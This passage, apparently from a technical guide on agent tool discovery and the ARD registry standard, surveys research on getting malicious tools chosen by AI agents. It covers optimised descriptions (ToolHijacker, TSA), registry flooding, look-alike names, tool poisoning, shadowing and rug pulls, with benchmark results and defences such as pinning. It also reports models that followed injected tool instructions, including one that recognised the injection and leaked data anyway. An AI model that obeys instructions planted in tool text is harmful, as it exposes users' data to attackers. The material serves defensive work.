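The check proves less on a shared domain. Version 0.5 includes an example in which an independent developer, Alice, publishes a weather tool with the identifier `urn:ai:hf.co:alice-dev:weather-agent`. Hugging Face owns hf.co, so verifying the domain would identify the platform, not Alice. In another version of the example, the tool's entry has an address on GitHub's hosting service and no trust data tying it to Hugging Face. A registry that applied the FAQ's rule strictly might have to reject that entry, even though it comes from the specification.

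A registry may also write the entries itself. For example, the identifier that ora.ai gave 0xinsider begins with `urn:air:ora.ai`. A successful check on that entry confirms that ora.ai wrote it, but 0xinsider may never have seen the description.

The trust data can also include attestations, which are links to documents such as SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor assesses a company's security controls. A host can ask the registry for only the entries that have attestations. However, the filter matches what the publisher wrote in the entry, so someone still has to open the report and check that a real auditor produced it and that it covers this service.

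The relevance score measures only how closely a server's description fits the request. CiteShelf scored 93 in the university's answer, but a malicious server with a well-written description could score just as high. Version 0.5 forbids hosts from treating the score as a rating of trust, compliance or safety. That rule binds whoever builds the host, but a language model that reads "score: 93" may well treat it as a recommendation unless the host removes or explains the number.

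A publisher can also sign the trust data. The signature covers only the `trustManifest` object, minus the signature field itself, so the rest of the entry, including `url`, is unprotected. An attacker who can edit CiteShelf's catalogue could replace the server's address with a hostile one, and the signature would remain valid. The FAQ presents signing as a way to confirm that nobody has altered "the record", which is too generous because the signature doesn't cover the address, the part an attacker would most want to change.

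specification.website describes another weakness. If the key for checking the signature is on the same domain as the catalogue, an attacker who takes over the domain can replace both. The site used to sign its own catalogue this way and has stopped. An HTTPS connection already shows that a file came from a domain, so a signature helps only if the key is somewhere the attacker can't reach.

The descriptions of the score and the signature come from version 0.5. Bu, Guha and Smith call version 0.91 "a repositioning, not a redefinition" and keep existing entries valid without changes, so both descriptions most likely still hold. But the specification changes often, so a builder should read the current verification rules before relying on them.

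A host can reduce its dependence on the registry by fetching the catalogue again from the publisher's domain before it connects. If the address in that catalogue differs from the one in the search result, the registry's copy is out of date or someone has tampered with it. This check doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the publisher's domain.

ARD's developers don't claim more than this. Their FAQ says ARD "verifies nothing and vouches for no one". It gives publishers a standard way to make claims about themselves, and leaves registries and hosts to check those claims and decide how to act on them.

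### How many publishers have a catalogue

Nine weeks after the date on the May draft, API Evangelist looked for the file on 43,834 domains, mostly belonging to companies that offer APIs. 37,751 domains responded, and nine publishers had a catalogue, or about one for every 4,200 domains that responded. The nine included Zapier, Airtable and Hugging Face. None met both the AI Catalog format and ARD's rules in full, and only four passed ARD's conformance test.

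Even among the eleven companies that contributed to the specification, API Evangelist found catalogues from only two, Hugging Face and Cisco, after checking 127 of their domains. Cisco's catalogue failed the conformance test.

These figures are from 31 July, before version 0.91 and the new file name, and adoption has probably grown since. But the sample favoured ARD, because companies with APIs have more reason than most to publish a catalogue. In the summer, an assistant that relied only on publishers' own catalogues would have had almost nothing to search.

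The specification also lets registries find services by scanning code repositories and package indexes, and the *ard-publish* package lets a publisher submit an MCP server directly, without a catalogue. The registry then connects to the server and indexes what the server returns. An index built this way can be large and useful, but not every entry comes from the publisher's domain.

### Who decides in three products

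GitHub's agent finder searches for tools on behalf of Copilot, the company's coding assistant. It uses ARD, and the customer chooses whether it searches GitHub's curated public catalogue or a private registry. Administrators can restrict what it finds through their existing Copilot settings.

Microsoft and GitHub, which it owns, describe what happens after the search slightly differently. Microsoft writes that Copilot can "dynamically discover and call" suitable tools during a task. GitHub says in its announcement that nothing is installed automatically, so the user stays in control of what gets connected. Both can be true if Copilot loads and calls tools from services that someone has approved and only suggests the others. A company considering the feature should test whether it works this way, using a server nobody has approved.

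Hugging Face's Discover searches much more widely. Microsoft describes it as a search over thousands of skills, machine-learning applications and MCP servers on Hugging Face and on other ARD services. Anyone with an account can publish on Hugging Face, so a result may come from a large company or from someone who has just signed up. The application that uses Discover has to decide what to do with the results.

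Claude's Suggested Connectors come only from Anthropic's directory. If the directory has no suitable citation manager, Claude cannot suggest one, even if a good one exists elsewhere. A listing means that Anthropic accepted the connector. The directory also has a verification label, which users could easily mistake for a security audit.

| Product | Who decides what it can find | Who decides what to connect |
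|---|---|---|
| GitHub's agent finder | GitHub, or the company that runs the private registry | The user, within the administrator's settings |
| Hugging Face's Discover | Publishers on Hugging Face and the operators of other ARD services | Whoever builds or uses the connected application |
| Claude's Suggested Connectors | Anthropic | The user, or an administrator in advance |

These differences matter more to the research assistant's user than which search finds the closest match. A user who ends up with a bad citation manager through Suggested Connectors can at least ask Anthropic why it was listed, while a user who got it through Discover may have only the publisher to ask.

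### Open discovery or curated directories

Microsoft bases its case for open discovery on the early web. Companies tried to organise web pages in directories edited by hand, but the editors couldn't keep up. Search engines took over because they could index a page without anyone submitting it. Microsoft expects the same to happen with tools, which it says already number in the hundreds of thousands. A developer may have published the right export tool last week, but an assistant that searches an edited directory won't find it until an editor adds it.

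The amount of work involved supports this argument. About 195 servers joined the MCP registry every day over the summer. If each took one hour to review, the work would require about 24 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week, not counting reviews of updates.

Curated directories also give their operators power over competitors. A company that runs a directory and sells its own citation manager can reject a rival or leave it waiting for review. Under ARD, the rival can publish a catalogue without anyone's permission and hope that another registry picks it up.

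A bad result can do more harm in a tool search than in a web search. A person who clicks on a bad web page usually goes back, but an agent that connects to a bad server may send it sixty references and an access token before anyone looks. Tool publishers also have the same incentive to manipulate rankings that led to years of trouble with web pages written to fool search engines.

Reviewers for a curated directory can reject a server before any agent sees it. How much this protects users depends on the review, which may check little more than whether the server works and whether its publisher is who it claims to be. The review can also become outdated, because the publisher can change the server after it passes.

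ARD's backers rely on curation too. The FAQ's main answer to the worry that ARD could help agents find malicious tools is that a curated registry returns only what its operator has vetted. GitHub curates its public catalogue, and Google sells a registry that lets companies control what their agents use. Microsoft stresses that whoever runs a discovery service controls the answers. The companies want an open format for publishing and searching, and expect most businesses to search a restricted list.

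Such a format is useful even to someone who trusts only curated lists. Microsoft compares ARD with DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. A company can use the same DNS service to look up both its private names and public ones. Similarly, a university could combine its own short list of approved tools with a publisher's or a library's list and let the assistant search all of them with one request. Today's directories are separate, so a developer has to write code for each.

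When the approved list has no match, the assistant can stop and let the user find and connect a citation manager by hand, which takes a few minutes. Searching a public registry instead would save that time, but the assistant may then give the user's data to a service that nobody has examined. While so few publishers have catalogues, the public search will often find nothing better, so a builder loses little by starting with a curated registry and treating a public result as a suggestion for a person to consider.

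## How an attacker gets a malicious tool chosen

Anyone, including an attacker, can publish a server in an open registry. Suppose an attacker publishes CiteShelf Sync, an imitation of the citation manager CiteShelf that stores references properly but also keeps a copy of everything it receives. The attack works if the research assistant chooses CiteShelf Sync over the real CiteShelf, and the assistant makes that choice by reading text that the attacker wrote.

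### The two probabilities

A search returns a short list of tools, and the model picks one of them. The attacker therefore has to succeed twice:

```text
P(attack) = P(on the short list) × P(picked, if on the list)
```

If CiteShelf Sync appears on the short list for 90% of requests for a citation manager, and the model picks it 80% of the time when it appears, the attack works on 72% of those requests. Halving either probability cuts that to 36%. The registry's operator has more influence over the first probability and the host's builder has more over the second, so each can weaken the attack independently.

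The formula applies only once the tool is in the index. In an open registry, the attacker only has to submit a record, but a developer who supplies their own library has to accept the tool first. If a person has to approve the connection, the chance of approval is a third factor in the formula.

*Agent Skill Security* (2026), which classifies attacks on skills, also separates attacks on retrieval from attacks on selection. A description has to resemble the user's request to reach the short list, and that resemblance would also give it a high relevance score in ARD. Getting picked from the list takes different text, which has to make the model more likely to choose that description than the others.

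### How ToolHijacker writes a description

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, built an attack called ToolHijacker that tries to raise both probabilities. They assume the attacker can publish a tool and knows which task to target, such as storing references, but can't send the agent test requests. The attacker also doesn't know how users word their requests, which other tools are available, how many results the search returns, or which search method and model the agent uses.

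The attacker makes up for this by testing on a simulated system. For each task, a language model writes five sample requests, and the attacker sets up a stand-in search, a stand-in model and some competing tools. The attacker then splits the malicious tool's description into two parts and optimises them separately.

The first part gets the tool onto the short list. A language model reads the sample requests and describes a tool that would answer all of them. In an embedding search, this description is close to the requests real users type.

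The second part gets the tool chosen. A language model writes several versions, and the stand-in model chooses between the malicious tool and four others for each sample request. The attacker keeps the versions that win most often, has them revised, and stops when one version wins every time. A variant of the attack edits the text token by token, using gradients, which show how changing each token would affect the stand-in models.

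Shi and colleagues tested ToolHijacker on 199 tools from MetaTool, a public benchmark, and on 9,650 from ToolBench, with seven tasks and 700 requests for each. The version of the attack that doesn't use gradients succeeded on 77.6% to 99.7% of requests, depending on the model and the data set. GPT-4o picked the malicious tool for 96.4% of requests on MetaTool and 85.1% on ToolBench. These rates are too high to be chance, because each MetaTool task also had four or five legitimate tools that could do the job.

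On ToolBench, the malicious tool made the five-item short list for 95.1% of requests. GPT-4o must therefore have picked it about 89% of the time when it was there. A test on one MetaTool task shows what each part of the description contributes:

| Text in the description | On the short list | Picked overall |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |
| Retrieval part only | 100% | 5% |
| Selection part only | 65% | 63% |

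With only the retrieval part, the malicious tool always reached the list, but the model almost never picked it. With only the selection part, the model picked the tool nearly every time it appeared on the list, but the search left it out for a third of requests.

The defences Shi and colleagues tested did badly. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions that appear in data, but the gradient-free attack succeeded on at least 90% of requests against both. One detector, which checks whether a text stops a model from following a known instruction, missed every malicious description. Another detector flags stretches of text to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught one of the seven gradient-free descriptions on MetaTool and none of the seven on ToolBench, where it also flagged about 3% of the legitimate tools (nearly 290).

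### Tests on newer models

All the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) ran ToolHijacker against GPT-5 and Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model from 2026. On the two data sets, it succeeded on 80.9% and 88.7% of requests with GPT-5, and on 71.6% and 62.4% with Qwen3.8. They gave each model ten tools directly, without a search, so these figures measure only the second probability.

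They also built their own attack, TSA, which starts from a legitimate tool's description. A language model repeatedly rewrites the description, using examples of winning and losing versions and favouring text that reads naturally. With GPT-5, TSA succeeded on 92.1% of requests in one data set and 90.1% in the other. With Qwen3.8, it succeeded on 75.2% in both. Preparing a description took less than five minutes per task on average.

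Some of that success is luck, since a neutral copy of a legitimate tool would presumably be chosen about half the time against one rival. But in a harder test against three legitimate tools that could all do the job, TSA still succeeded 75.9% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

TSA's descriptions are also harder to spot than ToolHijacker's. Shi and colleagues said their defences failed because ToolHijacker's text contains no obvious instructions. In the later study, however, ToolHijacker's descriptions contained open instructions to select the tool, and a detector based on a language model caught 85.3% of them but none of TSA's. People who ranked six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6) gave TSA's an average rank of 4.00 and the legitimate one 4.03. A user shown TSA's text in an approval box would have almost no chance of noticing the attack.

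*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested newer models on WebMCP, a way for web pages to offer tools to agents. Across five attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description, the average success rate fell from about 39% with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 30% with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Success rates varied widely by attack and model. One attack succeeded 78% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 38% with Claude Opus 4.6, while another never worked with Claude but succeeded 72% of the time with Gemini. A newer model may help, but a builder would have to test that model to find out how much.

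### Filling the whole short list

An attacker who can publish many tools may not need to persuade the model to choose one, because they can fill the search results so that every option is malicious. *ToolFlood* (2026) describes an attack in which a language model writes many tool names and descriptions, and a program keeps the ones that together match the widest range of requests. On ToolBench, these tools pushed all the legitimate ones out of the search results for up to 95% of requests, while making up only about 1% of the library.

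For comparison, 1% of the servers in the MCP registry in late August would be about 240, slightly more than joined on an ordinary day. An attacker interested only in citation managers would need far fewer. If the search returns five results, five well-written records could be enough.

### Imitated names

The simplest fraud is to give a malicious tool a name similar to another tool's. An attack in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) copies a tool that fetches article data from PubMed, a database of medical research, and adds `_v1` to its name. A model that sees both names can't tell which is the original and could take the copy for a newer version.

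Package names are easy to imitate because MCP has no firm naming custom. Developers add `mcp-` at the start, or `-mcp` or `-mcp-server` at the end. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 408 groups of packages on npm, a public package index, whose names differed only in such additions. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Most of these maintainers are probably honest developers who wrapped the same product, which makes fraud hard to spot. A user can't tell from the name `citeshelf-mcp-server` whether the package comes from CiteShelf, a volunteer or an attacker.

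Attackers also fake popularity. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that automated accounts downloaded malicious skills in bulk and posted positive reviews. One malicious skill reached the top of its category before anyone discovered it was malicious.

### Wording that appeals to models

An attacker can also get a tool chosen by editing its description, without imitating another tool's name or lying about what the tool does. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of the same tool and edited one description. GPT-4.1 preferred the copy listed first, using it correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so the researchers ran every test in both orders.

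Models used an edited copy of a tool more than seven times as often as the original when one sentence added to its description called it the most effective tool for its purpose and asked the model to use it whenever possible. Combining several edits raised the ratio to about twelve to one for GPT-4.1. Just stating that the tool was "actively maintained" made models choose the edited copy more than four times as often as the original.

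Claims of popularity and famous names had weaker effects. GPT-4.1 used a tool about 1.3 times as often as its copy when the tool's description claimed 100,000 users, and about 1.4 times as often when it named Google as the developer. Neither claim had much effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. The reasoning model o4-mini correctly used the copy with the sentence praising the tool and requesting its use in 87.2% of cases, and the original in none. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the effect sizes have probably changed since.

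An attacker can also split the persuasion between two texts. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes a skill and, separately, a reusable prompt. The two share distinctive technical wording, so the model matches them without being told to. The attack works only if the user has installed the skill and reuses the attacker's prompt, which makes it much less likely to succeed against any given user.

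A registry can remove a tool for fraud, such as impersonating CiteShelf or listing a function it doesn't have. It can hardly remove one for persuasive wording such as "actively maintained", which may be true and is ordinary marketing. The realistic aim with persuasion is to keep such wording from determining which tool an agent chooses.

### Ten ways to manipulate an Agent Card

Agents advertise themselves to other agents in much the same way. Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google released in April 2025, an agent's operator publishes an Agent Card, a file with the agent's name, description, skills and address. Another agent reads the card and decides whether to give that agent a task. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists ten ways to manipulate a card, all of which take effect before the first call. According to the paper, eight of them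 apply directly to MCP.

They also built a checking system called SECCARD and added each manipulation to 60 real cards. The table shows how often two of the models they tested in SECCARD caught each one.

| Manipulation | What the attacker does | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | Writes instructions to the agent that reads the card | 100% | 100% |
| Ranking manipulation | Adds exaggerated claims or unsupported figures | 100% | 75% |
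| Evaluator manipulation | Writes instructions to an automated checker | 97% | 88% |
| Skill deception | Advertises skills that differ from what the agent does | 98% | 85% |
| Skill chaining | Lists skills that look harmless but are dangerous together | 98% | 92% |
| Out-of-context skills | Adds skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose | 95% | 100% |
| Unicode tricks | Disguises text with look-alike characters | 100% | 98% |
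| Context pollution | Buries instructions in a lot of harmless text | 92% | 73% |
| URL pivot | Gives a deceptive address | 93% | 100% |
| Metadata gaps | Leaves out or contradicts information | 97% | 98% |

SECCARD first checks that a card has all the required fields. Fixed rules then score the card for warning signs such as invisible characters, suspicious addresses and unsupported superlatives. Separately, a language model called the judge reads the card and labels it benign, suspicious or malicious. The judge has no tools or memory, so an instruction in the card can at worst produce a wrong label. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues let each deployer decide how to combine the rules with the judge.

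The researchers looked for cards on 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid ones. Two people labelled the cards independently, settled their few disagreements, and classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent, and its marketing text included the claim that the agent "should be the top recommendation". The fixed rules rated this card only suspicious, while language-model judges flagged the sentence as an attempt to steer the choice.

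### What SECCARD's results mean for a deployer

The best judge, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of the manipulations in the altered real cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 untouched ones (1.7%). With so few untouched cards, the true rate of false flags could plausibly be as high as 9%. On the 310 cards as the researchers found them, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that people distrusted and flagged 5.0% of the benign ones.

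The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 260 manipulated cards and gave them to nine judges with the same instructions. GPT-5.5 caught 92.3%, while Mistral Nemo, a small open model, caught 25.8%. A deployer therefore learns very little from a supplier's claim that it checks cards with SECCARD unless the supplier also names the judge. Switching to a cheaper model could raise the share of missed attacks from about 8% to about 74%.

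Price and reputation are poor guides to which judge to use. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, caught 86.5% of the synthetic attacks, compared with 81.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and took about a third of the time. However, it wrongly flagged 28.4% of the benign cards from the internet. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 distrusted cards but also flagged 45.7% of the benign ones.

The check is practical only if it raises few false alarms. If judges did equally well on MCP servers, a registry that gains 195 servers a day would get about ten false alarms daily at GPT-5.5's 5.0% rate and about 89 at Haiku's. One person could review ten properly, but someone facing 89 would soon start approving them without looking. A deployer should test the chosen judge on its own mix of cards, count both false alarms and misses, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

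Even the best figures are for an attacker who doesn't adapt. A real attacker can test a card against the same judge and rewrite it until it passes. If each version had an independent 7.7% chance of getting past GPT-5.5, an attacker who wrote twenty versions would have an 80% chance of getting at least one through. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave such attackers to future work. They also measured whether judges recognise a manipulated card, not whether the card would have fooled an agent.

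### What a registry operator can do

A registry can compare names after removing additions such as `-mcp-server` and replacing look-alike characters. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP, recommends checking that names are unique and having publishers sign their tool definitions. But if the 408 groups on npm are typical, rejecting every similar name would mostly block honest developers. Showing the verified publisher beside each name, and marking the entry that comes from the product's own domain, would probably work better.

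Copied descriptions are easier to police. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* sampled servers at random and found no tool description that closely resembled one by a different author. A registry could therefore hold back any new description that nearly matches another publisher's, with very few false alarms. This check would catch a near-verbatim copy of CiteShelf's description, but perhaps not a copy that an attacker had rewritten with TSA.

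To counter flooding, the operator can limit how many results from one publisher appear in a short list. An attacker can open more accounts, so the limit works better if each account is tied to a domain or something else that costs money. To catch false capability claims, the operator can call the server with test data and compare the results with the description. That would expose a citation manager that can't store references, but not one that stores them and also keeps a copy for the attacker.

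### What a host can do

When the user has named a product, the host can ignore the descriptions and check the publisher's domain. A user who asks for CiteShelf should get the server from CiteShelf's own site, even if another server has a better description.

When the user hasn't named a tool, the host can control what the model reads about each one. A separate model without tools could reduce each description to what the tool does and which inputs it needs, leaving out praise, user numbers and famous names. The host could also have the model choose twice, with the tools in a different order each time. If the choice changes, the model had no strong reason for it, and the host can ask the user to choose. Both measures follow from Faghih and colleagues' findings, but how well they would protect against an optimised description is an open question.

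Faghih and colleagues doubt that training models to resist such wording can solve the problem, because nothing ties a description to what the tool does. They propose giving models a record of how each tool has behaved in past use, collected from other agents by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. An attacker would try to inflate a public record, as with the fake downloads and reviews. A university could start with its own logs, which outsiders can't inflate. Those logs wouldn't cover a tool that nobody there has used, so a person would still need to judge whether to connect to it the first time.

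## Tool descriptions that carry instructions, and tools that change after approval

Suppose the literature review has a length limit, and the user has approved a server that counts words. The model receives the word counter's definition alongside CiteShelf's and treats both as guidance. A sentence in the word counter's description can therefore change what the assistant does with CiteShelf, even if the assistant never calls the word counter.

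Once an attacker's tool is connected, the host loads its description even if the tool wouldn't rank first in a search or look better than its rivals. Tool search reduces this exposure somewhat, because the model then reads only the descriptions that a search returns.

### Poisoning, shadowing and rug pulls

Tool poisoning is prompt injection in a tool definition. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) credits the company Invariant Labs with the name. Typically, the definition includes an input that the tool doesn't need, and the description contains an instruction to fill it with the contents of a private file. The model reads the file with another tool, which the user approved for good reasons, and passes the contents to the attacker's server. The user may not notice, because the poisoned tool still returns the result they asked for, such as a word count.

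In shadowing, one tool's description changes how the assistant uses another tool. The word counter's description might include a false rule that every new reference must also go into a shared collection, which the attacker can read. The assistant then makes ordinary calls to CiteShelf with the user's own access. CiteShelf's definition and code are unchanged, and a host that monitors only the word counter's calls won't detect the attack. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) describes an automated version, MCP-ITP, which steers the use of a legitimate high-privilege tool without needing the model to call the poisoned one. Another attack, ShareLock, spreads its instructions over several descriptions, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time may find nothing wrong.

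In a rug pull, the server behaves well until someone approves it, and then it changes. Shen and colleagues list several ways to do this. The operator can replace the description, send requests to a different address, add a backdoor to the code, or let in a malicious update to a software package the server depends on. The operator can also make many small changes, none of which looks alarming. According to *ChainWatch* (2026), MCP gives the host's client software no built-in way to detect that a tool definition has changed since the user approved it.

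### Four attacks on seven hosts

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven hosts in November 2025. They connected each host to a malicious server and made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. One of the four poisoned tools tried to obtain files containing credentials. Another claimed priority over all other tools so it could log the user's requests. The third contained instructions for the model to show a link that hid its real destination, and the fourth contained instructions to download and run a script.

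| Host | Read files | Log requests | Disguise a link | Run a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

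The hosts stopped the attack in 16 of the 28 cases, partly stopped it in seven and didn't stop it in five. But much of the protection came from the models. Five of the seven hosts accepted tool descriptions without checking them, and the other two checked them only partially. Where the file attack failed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had usually refused to carry it out. Two of the "safe" results for disguised links came from hosts that run in a text terminal, where the model couldn't create such a link.

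The script results are also weaker evidence than they look. Cursor and Cline ran the script "when explicitly instructed", so those two failures may reflect obedience to the user more than poisoning.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model. Their test can't really establish this, because Cursor, the worst performer, used its default mix of models, while Gemini CLI and Langflow used different models from the rest. A fairer comparison is between Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code, which all ran Sonnet 4.5. The file attack failed in the first two and partly succeeded in Claude Code, so the host seems to make some difference. But the paper gives only one verdict for each pair, and a model that refuses once may comply on the next attempt.

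Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every input in an approval box before a tool call, but the user had to scroll sideways to read long values. Stolen text could sit outside the visible part of the box while the user approved what looked like a simple sum.

### How often models follow the instructions

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* measures how often attacks succeed across 2,000 attempts, which combine 65 user tasks with 304 legitimate tools and 405 malicious tools made by altering the legitimate ones. The tools actually run, and the benchmark then checks the files and programs on the test machine to see whether the attack worked.

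The twelve attack types include five single attacks and seven combinations, and they cover three stages of a tool call. While planning, the model can read instructions placed in a tool's description. When the model writes the call, the tool can ask for an input it doesn't need. After the call, the tool's reply can be disguised as a message from the user, or it can report a false error and present the attacker's instructions as the only fix. A legitimate tool can also return a document containing planted instructions.

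| Model | Instructions in a description | Unneeded input | Reply posing as the user | All twelve types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 98.8% | 0.3% | 37.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 93.8% | 46.9% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 36.3% | 7.5% | 30.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 92.5% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 95.0% | 91.8% | 58.6% |
| Average of all ten models | 20.2% | 76.5% | 45.7% | 40.4% |

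GPT-5 almost never followed instructions in a tool result that posed as a message from the user, but it followed instructions in a tool description about half the time. Its training had probably made it resist instructions in tool results but not in tool definitions. A builder who tests an agent only with malicious web pages and documents could easily miss this weakness.

The high rate for unneeded inputs shows that models tend to fill in whatever a tool's definition lists. The benchmark's example is a park-lookup tool that also asks for the name of the language model, which most models would not treat as sensitive. A request for a password would presumably succeed less often.

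The benchmark's developers argue that more capable models are more vulnerable, because an attack also requires the agent to use tools well. The results partly support this. The three Llama models followed instructions in a description less than 5% of the time and completed fewer tasks than the strongest models. But GPT-5 completed 84% of the user tasks, one of the highest rates, and was attacked successfully less often than average, so capability isn't the only factor.

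These models are from 2025 or earlier. The newest large test, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), covers 45 attack scenarios across 18 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and 12 software frameworks for building agents, for a total of 9,720 combinations. In some scenarios, the malicious text is in a tool's replies or input format instead of its description. The overall attack success rate was 22.9%.

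That figure combines three outcomes of very different severity. In 64.9% of the successes, the agent only called the attacker's tool. In another 23.0%, it also contacted the attacker's address, and in the remaining 12.1%, a planted secret reached the attacker. The secret therefore leaked in a little under 3% of all attempts. That is still a lot if an agent handles hundreds of requests a day and an attacker has managed to add a poisoned tool to it.

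Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes wrote that the attack was a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway. A monitor that looks for such remarks and stops the next call might catch these cases. The researchers read the code of all twelve frameworks and found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any of them.

### Filters and what they cost

The descriptions in these tests often contain explicit commands. In *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025) studied milder wording. They gave each of six office tools a normal description and an altered one that differed by a few words. For example, the altered description might say that a tool for searching project documents will also "prioritize employee-related context". They tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and a model they call LLaMA-3.5, although Meta's version numbers went from 3.3 to 4.

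Without added defences, 36% of trials ended in an unsafe tool call. The table shows the results with defences added, first separately and then together.

| Defence | Unsafe calls | Harmless calls wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 36% | 7% |
| Signed tool definitions | 29% | 9% |
| Fixed rules at the time of the call | 27% | 14% |
| A second model that reads each description | 22% | 19% |
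| All defences together | 15% | 22% |

Signing helped least because it only prevents later changes. A description that was already malicious when the publisher signed it still has a valid signature. The second model helped most, but it also blocked almost one in five harmless calls. With all the defenses switched on, the share of ordinary tasks that succeeded fell from 93.5% to 78.4%.

Poisoning was harder to stop than shadowing or rug pulls for all three models. GPT-5.3, for instance, blocked 60% of poisoning attempts, 73% of rug pulls and 85% of shadowing attempts. The researchers wrote the descriptions themselves and used a small set of simulated office tools, so the ranking of the defences is more useful than the exact percentages.

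*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* shows a similar trade-off. It scores each model by multiplying the share of tasks it completed by the share of attacks it resisted. Adding a trained detector called MCIP raised the average score only from 33.7% to 34.9%. It lowered GPT-5's score from 53.0% to 46.7%, because it stopped few additional attacks and blocked a good deal of legitimate work. A filter that helps a weak model can make a stronger one less useful overall, so a builder should measure completed tasks as well as blocked attacks.

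### Tools that change during a task

A tool can also change while the agent is working. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* tests this on web pages that offer tools to agents. The attacker controls a script that the page loads from elsewhere, such as an advertising script, and can use it to add or remove tools.

In one attack, the script cancelled a legitimate tool's registration and registered a malicious tool under the same name. This succeeded 94% of the time on average across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a second attack, the malicious tool took the name before the legitimate one could, which worked every time. The models had little chance to avoid the malicious tool, because they only ever had one tool with the expected name. Newer models did no better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the second attack, and only slightly better against the first.

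Both attacks were easy to notice because the agent finished the user's task less than 20% of the time. The malicious tool returned nothing useful, but the researchers point out that a more careful attacker could return believable results.

Adding a tool whose description presented it as a required step worked less often, 59% of the time. But the agent still finished the user's task in 81% of runs, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

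Timing mattered for both types of attack. In a separate test, swaps always worked if they were completed before the agent started, but never if they were made after it had read the tool list. A description added early in the task succeeded in 82% of runs, compared with 28% when the script added it just before the final step.

Two simple rules stopped data from reaching the attacker in every attack of either type. One tied each tool name to the web origin that first registered it and refused the same name from anywhere else. The other limited which inputs a third-party tool could receive. The agent still called the malicious tool in most attempts, but the tool received no sensitive data. Both rules ran in a test version of WebMCP, not in Chrome's own, and the attackers didn't adapt to them. Still, the result shows that a host can protect data even when the model has been fooled.

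### Malicious packages that people installed

Some publishers have used these methods on real users. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service but was not published by Postmark. The early versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The tool still sent email, so its definition did not need to change.

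In early 2026, Koi Security also examined the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and reported that 341 of 2,857 skills, or about 12%, were malicious. Many included instructions for the user to install a supposed prerequisite, which was actually software for stealing passwords. Anyone could read these instructions before installing the skill.

It is harder to say how common poisoned definitions are. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of them, though these signs don't prove that the publishers had bad intentions. Jamshidi and colleagues collected 420 tool descriptions from public examples and found that 24.5% contained risky wording, such as a request to include relevant context, though most of this was probably just careless writing.

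### Pinning the approved definition

A host can detect a changed tool description by recording the description the user approved and comparing every later version with it, which is called pinning. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) found that existing MCP defences concentrate on individual tools and leave gaps in the host, where this check belongs.

1. **Inspect the definition.** The host fetches the definitions from the server before it asks for approval. It should show the complete text, including the description of each input, without making the user scroll sideways. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) warns that attackers can hide instructions in characters of zero width, which a person can't see but a model can read. The host should remove such characters or make them visible. A separate model without tools can flag suspicious passages, but a plain keyword filter would stop a large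 share of honest tools.

2. **Store a fingerprint.** The host computes a hash, a short string that changes completely if even one character of the text changes. The hash should cover every field that the model or the host relies on:

```text
fingerprint = SHA-256(server address + name + description
                      + inputSchema + outputSchema + annotations)
```

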